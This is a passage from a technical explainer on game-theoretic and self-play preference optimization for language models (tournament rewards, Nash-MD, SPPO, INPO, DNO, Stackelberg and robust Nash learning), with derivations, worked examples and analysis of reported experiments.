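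In practice, SPO changes only the reward in the reinforcement learning algorithm. Swamy and colleagues kept a queue of 10 to 100 recent samples and rewarded each new sample by its win rate against the queue. This avoids drawing several samples per update, but it works only if every sample attempts the same task. Responses to different prompts can't be compared this way, so training a language model requires several samples for each prompt.

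The experiments used simulated robots and small choice problems, not language models. In one problem, three populations each had consistent preferences, but their combined preferences formed a cycle. SPO learned almost exactly the equilibrium mix of the three options, while a policy trained against a reward model settled on a single option. When a hidden reward determined every preference, SPO did about as well as the reward model approach or better, although Swamy and colleagues kept updating the reward model throughout training.

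With some comparisons flipped at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks and did noticeably worse on others. A reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, but SPO puts each error directly into the reward. The same concern applies to a language model's win rate when a judge gives only one verdict per pair.

### Replacing all pairs with a tournament

Comparing all pairs takes 28 judge calls for a group of 8 responses and 120 for a group of 16, or twice that if the judge sees each pair in both orders. A knockout tournament needs only K − 1 matches for K responses, but if two good responses meet in the first round, one of them is eliminated.

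Zhang and colleagues reduce this risk by seeding the bracket based on comparisons of each response with the policy's greedy answer. They pair the highest seed with the lowest, the second highest with the second lowest, and so on. The ranking depends on how far each response gets, with average scores breaking ties. Seeding and bracket together take 14 comparisons for a group of eight. They report that the resulting advantages are nearly as accurate as those from comparing all pairs, which they treat as the gold standard.

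Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tournament-GRPO*, use random brackets and repeat them. The reward calculation has six steps:

1. Sample K responses and set each one's points to zero.
2. Shuffle the responses and split them into heats of equal size.
3. Have a judge pick a fixed number of winners from each heat. Each winner gets one point and advances.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the winners until only the planned number of finalists is left.
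5. Run the whole tournament M times with new shuffles, adding up the points.
6. Rescale the points so that the group's lowest total becomes 0 and its highest becomes 1. Add 1 if the response has the correct format, and compute GRPO advantages.

A knockout tournament among eight responses, compared two at a time, takes 4 + 2 + 1 = 7 judge calls. The winner gets three points, the other finalist two, the losing semifinalists one each and the rest none. The points always add up to 7, so the argument about win rates also applies here, and the policy learns to produce responses that win more rounds against frozen copies of itself.

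Repeating the tournament reduces the effect of unlucky pairings. Even with a perfect judge, the second-best of eight responses has a one in seven chance of meeting the best one in the first round and getting no points. If the tournament is run three times, the chance of this happening every time is about 0.3%.

The rescaling in step 6 has no effect when all responses have the same format reward, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation undoes it. When some responses break the format, the rescaling makes the difference between the most and fewest points count as much as correct formatting, even if that difference is a single point.

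### Why fewer comparisons might score better

Yang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write research reports using a search engine. The judge was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, which followed a grading rubric that GPT-4o had written for each prompt. The table compares all-pairs win rates with tournaments in heats of two, using eight responses per prompt. The first two test columns show the same judge's scores on Deep Research Bench after one and two epochs of training. In the third, a judge from the Qwen3 family rescored the one-epoch policies. The last column shows results on a test of medical answers.

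| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Training hours | One epoch | Two epochs | One epoch, new judge | HealthBench Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 28 | 88.6 | 46.25 | 50.57 | 35.50 | 51.69 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 59.7 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 38.64 | 51.30 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 62.9 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 42.02 | 52.54 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 67.8 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 38.71 | 51.56 |
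| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73.1 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 43.06 | 51.05 |

After one epoch, the model trained with three tournaments scored 6.03 points higher than the model trained by comparing all pairs, and its training used a quarter fewer judge calls. This is surprising because the judge evaluates every possible match when all pairs are compared.

Chance could explain much of the gap. Each result comes from a single training run, and the scores don't rise steadily with the number of tournaments. Going from three tournaments to four lowered the one-epoch score by 5.95 points, almost as much as the gap to all pairs. The three-tournament policy got worse in the second epoch and fell below the all-pairs policy. With heats of four and two winners per heat, one tournament per group scored 48.79 after one epoch, but three scored 42.60 and eight 41.17. Extra comparisons seem unlikely to lower scores that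 much, so differences between runs are probably large.

Yang and colleagues also scored the same policies three times and found standard deviations of at most 0.1 points. They conclude that the improvements are stable, but repeated scoring measures only the noise in scoring a finished policy. Training each policy again with new random seeds would show how much the policies themselves vary.

Tournaments may also have a real advantage, because they favor the best response much more strongly than all-pairs win rates do. With a perfect judge, the best of eight responses gets 3 points per tournament and the second-best gets 1.43 on average. That gap is 52% of the distance between the best and worst responses, compared with 14% for all-pairs win rates. If only one response in a group is really good, concentrating the update on it may speed up learning. With a noisy judge, however, this could reinforce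 a response that won by luck.

The order in which the judge sees the responses might also matter. Yang and colleagues describe shuffling the responses before each tournament round but not for the all-pairs comparison, which uses one call per pair. If the all-pairs prompts follow the order of sampling, the first response sampled is shown first in all seven of its comparisons and the last is never shown first. If the judge also picks the first of two equal responses 73% of the time, as in the anchor example, those two would get win rates of 0.73 and 0.27 even if all eight were equally good. This wouldn't favor any kind of response on average, but it would add a lot of noise. Running both the tournament and all pairs with random orders would test this explanation.

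Under the new judge, all four tournament policies beat the all-pairs policy, by 3.1 to 7.6 points, so overfitting to the training judge doesn't seem to explain the result. But the order among the four changed, and the policy trained with three tournaments fell from first to third. On the medical test, only the policy trained with two tournaments beat the all-pairs policy, by less than a point.

The savings are better established than the gain in quality. They don't depend only on the number of judge calls, since four tournaments used as many calls as comparing all pairs but took 15.5 fewer hours.

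### Copeland scoring with the policy as its own judge

*SERL* (Ou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same model to write responses and judge them. The model writes four responses to a prompt, then compares every pair four times, twice in each order. A response's reward is the fraction of all verdicts in the group that favor it.

Ou and colleagues call this Copeland-style scoring. The classical Copeland method gives a candidate one point for each opponent it beats by a majority, whatever the margin. SERL counts every verdict, so a 4–0 win is worth more than a 3–1 win. In the earlier cycle, A, B and C tie under classical Copeland scoring, while SERL's rewards would on average put A first, then C and B.

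The model also learns to judge responses. Each verdict earns +1 if it agrees with the overall ranking that all the verdicts produce, −1 if it contradicts that ranking, and 0 if the two responses are tied. GRPO trains the model on responses and verdicts together, with no KL penalty. The verdict reward measures consistency with the other verdicts, not accuracy, so a judge that always preferred the more formal response would earn the maximum whenever formality put the responses in a clear order.

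SERL raised the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 from 52.4% to 59.9%. The best of the other self-improvement methods that Ou and colleagues tried reached 54.7%. SERL reached 54.5% without the reward for consistent verdicts and 54.0% without swapping the order of the responses. Training only the model's judging ability lowered the win rate slightly, to 51.5%.

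Ou and colleagues also had to control length, because the judge favored longer responses. They ignored a verdict if the winner's length differed from the loser's by 20% or more, and they multiplied each remaining win by the loser's length divided by the winner's. These rules kept summaries at around 600 tokens on average, whereas without them the average passed 1,000 within a few training iterations.

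The length rules also stop the rewards in a group from having a fixed sum. If two responses differ too much in length, neither earns any reward from that comparison, so a response much shorter than all the others in its group scores zero even if the judge always prefers it. The rules keep length stable partly by discouraging any departure from the group's usual length, even when a shorter summary is better.

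## Training against a moving opponent: the equilibrium and the updates that reach it

Suppose a judge prefers response A to B, B to C, and C to A, each with probability 0.8. No scalar reward can represent these preferences, because it would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A). A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equally many comparisons of each pair gives all three responses the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair. If the data contain no comparisons between A and C, the model ranks A first and predicts that A beats C 94% of the time, although the true probability is 20%.

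A fixed anchor doesn't solve the problem, because the response that training favors depends on the anchor. Training favors C when the anchor is A, B when the anchor is C, and A when the anchor is B. A developer who keeps replacing the anchor with the response that training last favored will cycle through all three forever.

People with consistent preferences can still produce a cycle as a group. If three equal groups rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability 2/3. Any consistent ranking agrees with at most two of these three preferences, so the three probabilities can add up to at most 2 for any mix of such people. In the earlier example, the judge's probabilities add up to 2.4. Disagreement between people can't fully explain that cycle, so the judge itself must be inconsistent, perhaps because it responds to tone in one pair and accuracy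 in another.

### The preference game

Write P(π beats π′) for the probability that a response sampled from policy π beats one sampled from π′. In the preference game, one player picks π to raise this probability and the other picks π′ to lower it. The first player can guarantee

v = max over π of min over π′ of P(π beats π′).

By the minimax theorem, the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. Since P(π beats π′) = 1 − P(π′ beats π), swapping the players turns v into 1 − v, so v = ½. Some policy therefore wins at least half the time against every opponent. If both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so this is a Nash equilibrium. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) calls such a policy a von Neumann winner.

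In the cycle, the equilibrium is to produce A, B and C equally often. Against that mix, each response wins (0.5 + 0.8 + 0.2)/3 = 50% of the time. If one response beats every other more than half the time, the equilibrium is to always produce it. In the earlier example, where 60% of raters ranked A, B, C and 40% ranked B, C, A, adding C to the data made the reward model score B above A. The equilibrium stays at A, which beats each of the others 60% of the time.

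Because the game is symmetric, one policy can play both sides, as in SPO.

### One step of the update

Let π_t be the policy after t updates. A natural next policy beats π_t more often without moving far from it:

π_{t+1} = the π that maximizes η P(π beats π_t) − KL(π ‖ π_t),

where η is the step size. This is the standard KL-regularized problem with π_t as the reference policy and η P(y beats π_t) as the reward, so it has the same kind of solution:

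π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_t(y) exp(η P(y beats π_t)).

This rule, called multiplicative weights, is a form of mirror descent. DNO, SPPO and INPO fit a language model to updates of this kind.

Start with shares of 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.2 for C, and take η = 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Win rate against the policy | 0.53 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Share × exp(win rate) | 0.849 | 0.452 | 0.350 |
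| New share | 0.514 | 0.274 | 0.212 |

C has the highest win rate because it beats A, the most common response. A gains too, since B is still more common than C.

### Why the policy circles while its average converges

As C becomes common, B starts to win. Then B becomes common and A wins again. Near the uniform policy, one cycle takes about 37 updates at η = 1.

Each lap also ends slightly farther from the uniform policy. The win rates of A, B and C against any policy add up to 1.5, so an update changes the sum of the three log shares by 1.5η − 3 log Z, where Z is the normalizing sum. Since the policy wins half the time against itself, Jensen's inequality gives log Z ≥ η/2, so the product of the shares can't rise. That product is largest at the uniform policy. In the step above, it fell from 0.0300 to 0.0298. Smaller steps slow the drift but don't bring the policy closer to uniform.

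The average of all the policies still converges. Take logarithms of the update and add them up over T steps. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so log Z ≤ η/2 + η²/8, and the sum gives

P(y beats the average policy) ≤ ½ + log(1/π₁(y)) / (ηT) + η/8.

The left side holds because a response's win rate against an average of policies is the average of its win rates against each policy. After 1,000 updates from the starting shares above, with the best fixed η, no response beats the average policy more than 52.8% of the time.

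Convergence of the average policy isn't very useful for language models. Averaging the network parameters doesn't give the average policy, so to sample from it a developer must store every past policy and pick one at random for each prompt. The bound is also weak for long texts. A 200-token response might start with a probability of e^(−200), and after 1,000 updates the upper bound on its win rate is still 82%. Developers therefore want last-iterate convergence, in which the final policy approaches the equilibrium.

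### How a KL penalty stops the circling

If both players pay a KL penalty for leaving the reference policy, the update becomes

log π_{t+1}(y) = (1 − ηβ) log π_t(y) + ηβ log π_ref(y) + η P(y beats π_t) + constant.

Each step now pulls the policy part of the way back to π_ref. With a uniform reference policy, β = 0.1 and η = 1, the distance to equilibrium shrinks by about 8% per step once the policy is near it.

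The policy converges only if the pull outweighs the outward drift. With β = 0.01, this requires η below about 0.66. At η = 1, the distance still grows by about 0.5% per step. A weaker KL penalty therefore requires smaller steps and more of them.

### Nash-MD

Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, brought this approach to language models. They fit a pairwise preference model instead of a reward model, then look for the equilibrium of a regularized game with payoff

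P(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

Each player's objective includes a penalty for its own distance from the reference policy. These penalties make the equilibrium unique. Without them there can be infinitely many equilibria, for example when two responses are paraphrases that win equally often against every response.

They favor a pairwise model partly because a reward model's ranking depends on the pool of responses in its training data, as with the Borda count. If the pool consists of a policy's own samples, the reward model ranks responses by their win rate against that policy. In the cycle with shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it ranks C first. If it is refitted after C becomes common, it ranks B first, so repeated rounds of RLHF with new data can also keep moving around the cycle. A perfect pairwise model would stay the same in every round, though a real one must still extrapolate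 to pairs unlike those in its data.

Their algorithm, Nash-MD, changes the opponent. Instead of the current policy, it uses a geometric mixture of the current and reference policies:

π_mix(y) ∝ π_t(y)^(1−ηβ) π_ref(y)^(ηβ),

π_{t+1}(y) ∝ π_mix(y) exp(η P(y beats π_mix)).

With a uniform reference policy, η = 1 and β = 0.1, the shares 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a mixture of 0.48, 0.31 and 0.21. The next policy is 0.50, 0.28 and 0.22. The KL distance from the equilibrium falls from 0.070 to 0.058, whereas the unpenalized update raised it to 0.072.

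The convergence proof shows that, with π* as the regularized equilibrium,

KL(π* ‖ π_{t+1}) ≤ (1 − ηβ) KL(π* ‖ π_t) + 2η².

The first term shrinks because the mixture lies closer to the reference policy. The game adds nothing to the distance, because π* wins at least half the time against the mixture once the penalties are included. The 2η² term is the error from taking finite steps. With step sizes of 2/(β(t + 2)), the distance after T steps is at most 8/(β²(T + 1)). Guaranteeing a distance of 0.1 takes about 8,000 steps at β = 0.1 and 800,000 at β = 0.01.

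Mirror descent against the current policy also converges in the regularized game, but the known rate depends on the smallest nonzero probability under the reference policy, which is extremely small for a language model. The Nash-MD bound doesn't depend on that probability, but it assumes exact win rates and a tabular policy with a separate probability for every response.

### The summarization experiment

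For language models, Munos and colleagues replace the exact update with a policy gradient. They sample y from the policy and y′ from the opponent, and multiply ∇log π(y | x) by

P(y beats y′ | x) − ½ − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Sampling whole responses from the geometric mixture is impractical, so the implemented algorithm mixes the two models' scores for each next token. This gives a somewhat different distribution over full responses. The algorithm also keeps the reference policy's weight in the mixture constant, whereas in the theorem it shrinks to zero. With a constant weight, training generally settles on a policy that does well against the mixture, and this policy is not quite the equilibrium.

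The policies in the experiments were trained to summarize Reddit posts, and PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model, compared the summaries. All the policies started from the same fine-tuned model, which was also the reference policy.

| Reference policy's weight in the opponent | Win rate against the RLHF policy | Win rate against the self-play policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (self-play) | 48.9% | – |
| 0.125 | 59.8% | 59.2% |
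| 0.25 | 51.9% | 50.4% |
| 0.375 | 56.1% | 54.5% |
| 0.5 | 50.1% | 49.9% |
| 0.625 | 43.6% | 45.1% |
| 0.75 | 28.4% | 31.0% |
| 1 (frozen reference policy) | 14.8% | 21.1% |

The policy with a weight of 0.125 beat all 13 other models. Munos and colleagues say they didn't intend the experiment to show that one method is superior, because the RLHF policy used a reward model while the others used a preference model, and the two models may differ in quality. They also used the same hyperparameters for all the game-based methods. The drop from 59.8% to 51.9% and the rise to 56.1% suggest that the best weight is uncertain.

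The poor result for the frozen opponent is much clearer. That policy trained only to beat the reference policy, but it did so less often (94.3% of the time) than self-play (98.3%) or RLHF (99.0%). Saturation probably explains much of this, as with a weak anchor, so the benefit of a moving opponent here may have little to do with cycles.

### Magnetic, optimistic, extragradient and proximal updates

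Later methods try to make the last policy converge faster, or to reach the equilibrium of the original game instead of the regularized one. The table shows how each idea changes the distance to the uniform policy in the three-way cycle, for small distances and η = 1.

| Update | Win rates it uses | Change in distance per step |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Against the current policy | +1.5% |
| Magnetic, β = 0.1 | Against the current policy, plus a pull toward a uniform magnet | −8% |
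| Optimistic | Twice the current win rates minus the previous ones | −1.6% |
| Extragradient | Against a trial policy one step ahead | −1.5% |
| Proximal point | Against the policy that the update itself produces | −1.5% |

Magnetic methods pull every update toward a fixed policy called the magnet. When the magnet is the reference policy, this is the KL-penalized update above. *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (Cai, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that such regularization lets standard gradient methods converge at a linear rate (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step). But they converge to the equilibrium of the modified game. Getting within ε of the original equilibrium requires a penalty proportional to ε and about log(1/ε)/ε steps, and the developer must choose ε in advance.

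Optimistic updates extrapolate each win rate from its latest change. If C's win rate has just risen from 0.54 to 0.56, the update uses 0.58. Anticipating the opponent's next change turns the outward spiral inward, without a KL penalty or extra comparisons. Extragradient methods take a trial step, measure win rates against the resulting policy, then return to the starting policy and use those win rates for the real step, which takes two rounds of comparisons per update.

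For the versions that use ordinary gradients, Cai and colleagues report that the last policy's error falls in proportion to 1/√T in any two-player zero-sum game, and no faster in the worst case. With optimistic multiplicative weights, the version closest to language model training, the last policy can take arbitrarily long to converge, depending on the game. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (2025) proves that this version converges at a linear rate if some equilibrium gives every response a positive probability. An earlier proof required a unique equilibrium. The three-way cycle meets the new condition, but stops meeting it if we add a response D that loses to all the others, and most possible texts are like D.

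Cai and colleagues also show how to modify any method whose average policy converges so that its last policy converges, at a rate proportional to log d / T for d possible responses. The logarithm matters because d grows exponentially with the length of the text. The result applies when payoffs are linear in each player's probabilities, as they are in the preference game without KL penalties. It also assumes that policies are stored as tables of probabilities, whereas a neural network would have to learn to represent the new policies.

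A proximal point method solves a sequence of regularized games. It finds the equilibrium with the current policy as the reference, makes that equilibrium the new reference, and repeats. Because the reference changes each round, the penalty no longer ties the final policy to the original model. The method also works with large steps. With β = 0.1, which corresponds to η = 10, each round roughly halves the distance in the example, but each round requires solving a game.

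*Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) applies this to policies with trainable parameters, a more realistic setting than tabular policies. It first analyzes simple self-play with policy gradients and shows that this is equivalent to an online version of IPO. Self-play converges with high probability, but the analysis points to a possible stability problem. To address this, the paper places the self-play updates inside a proximal point method, and the last policy again converges with high probability.

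Most of these results take the win rates as known. In practice, training provides information about a response only if some policy samples it. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) constructs a game in which the number of samples INPO needs grows exponentially with 1/β. At β = 0.01, INPO would still be far from equilibrium with 95% probability after about 900 million samples, though at β = 0.1 the same bound is negligible. This is a worst case, but it shows that an update can converge quickly in theory while missing the responses that matter. Nan and colleagues remove the exponential dependence by also sampling from an explorer policy, which searches for opponents in poorly covered parts of the game.

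### Is the equilibrium what developers want?

An equilibrium can be a mixture, so two people who ask the same question may get different answers by chance. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, consider this undesirable where consistency and reliability matter. Munos and colleagues see it as an advantage because a mixture reflects the diversity of preferences. They also point out that the equilibrium changes smoothly with the population. In their example, three groups of nearly equal size produce a cycle, and a tiny change in group sizes makes the reward-maximizing policy switch completely from one response to another, while the equilibrium hardly changes. However, this comparison leaves out the KL penalty, which makes the optimal policy under a scalar reward change smoothly too. A mixture also doesn't give each group its preferred response,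 whereas a user-conditioned policy can.

The equilibrium also doesn't depend on how strongly people prefer one response to another. In the Pell Grant example, the unpenalized equilibrium always leaves the grant out. A response that wins 51% of comparisons against every competitor gets probability 1, the same as a response that wins 99%. A scalar reward fitted to the same comparisons has the same limitation with the grant. The comparisons don't record how strongly people prefer a response, and changing the objective can't recover that information.

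The choice of β can affect the equilibrium as much as the preferences do. The table gives the regularized equilibrium of the cycle when the reference policy has shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

| β | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.21 |
| 0.1 | 0.41 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.34 |

At β = 1, the policy mostly copies the reference policy, and at β = 0.01 it is nearly uniform. The KL penalty has the same influence in scalar RLHF, so this is no reason to prefer a scalar reward. But with the penalty, the guarantee that no policy beats this one more than half the time holds only after subtracting the penalties. A developer who wants the unpenalized guarantee needs a very small β or a proximal method.

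Cycles may also be too rare to matter. *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty* (Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) checked PairRM, a pairwise judge, on real model outputs and found cycles in 1.4% of triples. The closest Bradley-Terry model differed from PairRM's win probabilities by 3.1 percentage points on average. For this judge, a scalar reward would be a good approximation on most prompts. Cycles are probably more common among responses of similar quality, which a well-trained policy produces, but the 1.4% figure doesn't test that. Counting cycles in single yes-or-no verdicts would exaggerate the problem, because three equally good responses judged by coin flips form a cycle a quarter of the time.

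The rarity of preference cycles weakens the theoretical case for the preference game more than the practical one. Even without cycles, the equilibrium doesn't depend on which other responses are in the pool, and training against a moving opponent keeps comparisons informative.

### Stackelberg learning: a leader and a follower

Pásztor and colleagues replace simultaneous play with turns. A leader writes a response, and a follower sees it and tries to write a better one. The leader learns to produce responses that hold up against the follower's improvements. This game has a unique equilibrium if both players have KL penalties and their reference policies give every response a positive probability. Without penalties, it always has an equilibrium in which neither player randomizes.

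Suppose 40% of people rank the responses ABC, 35% rank them BCA, and 25% rank them CAB. Then A beats B 65% of the time, B beats C 75% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. The follower answers A with C, B with A, and C with B. The leader therefore picks A, which loses to the follower's answer less often than B or C does. The Nash equilibrium would instead be a mix of 50% A, 20% B and 30% C. If the three groups were the same size, each response would lose equally often, and the leader would have no reason to prefer any of them.

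The follower is also useful after training, when a dissatisfied user asks for another attempt. If there are three equal groups and the user likes A best, three independent samples from the uniform Nash policy include A 70% of the time. A leader's response followed by two follower responses always includes A, because each follower response moves to the next option in the cycle.

One language model can play both leader and follower. As the follower, it sees the leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. Pásztor and colleagues give the follower a higher learning rate so that it can keep up with the leader. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion parameters and scored them with the preference model used in training. Against a Nash-MD policy, the leader won 50.3% of the time and the follower won 59.4%. The follower has the advantage of revising an existing answer, but revising didn't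 help the Nash-MD policy, whose revisions beat its original answers only 49.3% of the time. The Stackelberg follower's revisions beat those same answers 60% of the time.

In this comparison, the best Nash-MD policy had a reference weight of 0.75, which did badly in the summarization experiment. The best weight evidently depends on the task and the other hyperparameters.

Pásztor and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Its length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 8.8% to 35.0% for the leader and 44.6% for the follower, which makes the second attempt. Accuracy on the instruction-following test IFEval rose from 67.5% to 71.7% for the leader but fell to 61.9% for the follower. The training algorithm so far has only an average-iterate guarantee.

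### Robust Nash alignment: an opponent that can change the judge

Every method so far treats the preference model as correct. Suppose it estimates that A beats B 52% of the time, B beats C 80% of the time, and C beats A 80% of the time. The equilibrium policy then produces A and B about 48% of the time each and C about 3% of the time. But if A actually beats B only 48% of the time, B beats both A and C more often than not, and the equilibrium policy should always produce B. Ahmed and colleagues call this vulnerability to small errors "fragile consensus".

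A small error in the win probabilities can change which responses a policy produces without lowering its win rate much. Here, the original mixture still wins 48% of the time against B. In general, if every win probability is off by at most ε, any policy's win rate against any opponent is also off by at most ε.

Ahmed and colleagues protect against larger errors by letting an adversary choose both the opponent and the preference probabilities:

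max over π of min over π′ and p of P_p(π beats π′) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) + β KL(π′ ‖ π_ref).

The adversary can choose any set of preference probabilities p whose total KL divergence from the estimates is at most ρ. With ρ = 0.2, it can move the probability for one comparison from 50% to about 20%.

Solving this problem exactly is hard because the best opponent and the worst p depend on each other. The algorithm therefore solves an easier game with four players: the policy, its opponent, the preference probabilities, and a multiplier that penalizes the adversary for exceeding the budget. All four make optimistic updates. The averaged policy approaches the best worst-case value, up to an error term that doesn't vanish with more training. Without an additional condition, this term is at least ρ/(4β). At ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, it is at least 1, as large as the range of win rates, so the guarantee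 is uninformative at those settings.

The method did better in tests than this bound suggests. On 60 small games with one nearly tied pair, a version of the method that solves the adversary's problem exactly came within 0.0014 of the best worst-case value at ρ = 0.2 and β = 0.05, while the ordinary Nash policy fell short by 0.032. But the policy trained with ρ = 0.4 was too cautious when the adversary's actual budget was 0.05, and it did worse than the ordinary Nash policy in all 60 games.

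Ahmed and colleagues also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to summarize Reddit posts, with PairRM supplying the preferences. Three language models not used in training then compared its summaries with those of a Nash-MD policy.

| Training budget ρ | DeepSeek-R1 | Gemma 4 | Nemotron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 70.8% | 57.7% | 49.2% |
| 0.05 | 62.5% | 61.5% | 73.2% |

The robust policy won five of the six comparisons, and one was nearly even. No budget was best for every judge. The robust method differs from Nash-MD in two ways. It makes adversarial changes to the preferences, and it trains a separate opponent where Nash-MD uses a mixture with the reference policy. Training with that opponent but without the adversarial changes would show how much of the gain comes from robustness.

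## Running self-play in practice and what it has achieved

The updates in the previous section need the exact win rate of every possible response, but a developer has only a few sampled responses per prompt and a judge's assessments of them, and can usually run only a few rounds of training. Three methods from 2024 replace the exact update with a loss on a batch of samples: SPPO (Wu, Sun and colleagues, *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*), INPO (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*), and DNO (Rosset, Cheng and colleagues, *Direct Nash Optimization*).

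All three follow roughly the same loop:

1. Sample several responses to each prompt from the current policy π_t.
2. Have a preference model or judge compare or rate them.
3. Turn the results into a target for each response, or into pairs of better and worse responses.
4. Train the policy on this dataset to get π_{t+1}.
5. Use π_{t+1} to supply the next round's samples, and decide whether it also becomes the new reference policy.

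The opponent is just whichever policy supplied the competing samples, so refreshing the opponent means sampling again.

### Opponent, old data and reference

| Method | Opponent | Reference in the loss | Old data |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Policy at the start of the round | The same policy | Not reused |
| INPO | Policy at the start of the round | That policy and the original model | Not reused |
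| DNO, practical version | Policy at the start of the round, plus a stronger model's answers | Policy at the start of the round | Some earlier pairs |
| Online DPO | Current policy, sampled again for every batch | Original model | Not reused |

SPPO's main experiments used three rounds, each on a different third of about 60,000 prompts, as did an independent re-implementation of DNO in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences* (Tsai, Nanda and colleagues, 2026). Within a round, the policy keeps changing while its training samples stay the same, so the samples gradually become out of date. Tsai and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues in which refreshing the samples every few updates worked about as well as refreshing them after every update. But one round of DNO can contain about 2,000 updates, so the experiment doesn't show that three refreshes are enough.

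Reusing old pairs can stop the policy from forgetting how to beat its earlier versions, but their labels may be out of date, because a response that beat the first policy's samples may lose to the third's. DNO reuses pairs without re-rating them. Nan and colleagues' method also keeps earlier responses, but re-estimates their win rates against the current policy. They report that a practical version improved on their RLHF and self-play baselines with the same amount of computation.

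Updating the reference model each round limits how far the policy moves in that round, but not in total. With a fixed reward, three rounds at a given β would have the same optimum as one round at β/3. INPO avoids this by also penalizing divergence from the original model.

### SPPO: fitting log-probabilities to win rates

Taking logarithms of the multiplicative-weights update gives

log(π_{t+1}(y) / π_t(y)) = η P(y beats π_t) − log Z.

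SPPO estimates the win rate from K samples, replaces log Z with η/2, and minimizes

(log(π(y) / π_t(y)) − η (P̂(y beats π_t) − ½))².

A response that wins half the time should therefore keep its current probability. Wu and colleagues see giving each response its own target as an advantage over DPO. DPO only widens the gap between two responses, and it can do so even as the better one becomes less likely.

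The constant η/2 approximates log Z accurately only when the step size η is small. Suppose a policy produces two responses equally often and the first beats the second 80% of the time, so their win rates against the policy are 0.65 and 0.35. At η = 1, log Z is 0.51, close to the assumed 0.5. At η = 10, log Z is 5.86 instead of the assumed 5, and the first response would need a probability of 2.24 to match the target.

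Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. At that step size, the exact update would move almost all the probability to whichever response has the highest win rate. In the three-way cycle with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, C's lead of only 0.03 over A in win rate would multiply C's odds against A by e^30. Zhang and colleagues warn that jumping to the best response is unstable. SPPO probably avoids the jump because training stops long before the policy reaches its targets. Wu and colleagues used a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ and kept the model from the first epoch of each round. The learning rate and the stopping point therefore determine the real step size much more than η does.

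This means that SPPO's convergence theorem no longer applies, because it assumes that each round fits its target exactly and that η scales as 1/√T for T rounds. The theorem is also about the average of the policies from all rounds, while developers use the final policy.

Estimating win rates more accurately made little difference in SPPO, which samples five responses per prompt and trains on the ones that the preference model ranks highest and lowest. After three rounds, the model's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 28.5% when the training win rates were estimated from all five responses, and 28.3% when they were estimated from only the two selected responses.

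### INPO: learning from single verdicts

INPO uses the KL-penalized update from the previous section, which stays close to both π_t and the original reference policy. For two responses, define

h(y, y′) = log(π(y) / π(y′)) − (1 − ηβ) log(π_t(y) / π_t(y′)) − ηβ log(π_ref(y) / π_ref(y′)).

Under the exact update, h equals η times the difference between the two responses' win rates. INPO doesn't estimate those win rates. It samples two responses, gets one verdict, and minimizes

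(h(y_w, y_l) − η/2)².

In the example with two responses, the target for the first over the second is +η/2 in 80% of their comparisons and −η/2 in the other 20%. The average is 0.3η, which is η times the difference between their win rates, 0.65 and 0.35. With more responses, the average target for one pair can differ from η times the win-rate gap, but h is one term for the first response minus one for the second, so the best fit over all pairs still recovers the exact update.

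This works only if both responses are independent samples from π_t. Keeping only the best and worst of five responses, as SPPO does, or reusing old pairs would change the target.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the last policy converges if every round performs the exact update, but their bound isn't useful for short runs. After three rounds at β = 0.1, the upper bound on the KL distance from the equilibrium is at least 640.

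INPO, starting from a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B model, reached a length-controlled win rate of 42.6% on AlpacaEval 2 and a win rate of 37.8% on Arena-Hard. Zhang and colleagues report a relative improvement of at least 27.7% over the best online RLHF methods they compared against.

### DNO: from win rates to repeated DPO

DNO's theoretical version applies the logistic function σ to the true difference between two responses' win rates and to the difference implied by the policy, then trains the policy to make the two results match. Win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the target, σ of the true difference, never exceeds σ(1), about 0.73.

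The practical version rescales the rewards, keeps only pairs with a large difference in rating, and treats every target as 1. The loss then becomes the DPO loss, with π_t as the reference. A target of 0.73 sets how far apart the policy should push two responses, but with a target of 1 the loss keeps falling as the gap widens. The real step size therefore depends on when training stops, as with SPPO.

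A judge also rates each response instead of comparing pairs. Ratings put the candidates in order, so they can't represent cyclic preferences. If a response's rating doesn't depend on the other candidates, the method has no opponent and is just DPO repeated on fresh samples. The ratings may still depend partly on the other candidates, because the judge sees all the candidates for a prompt together.

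### An independent test of DNO

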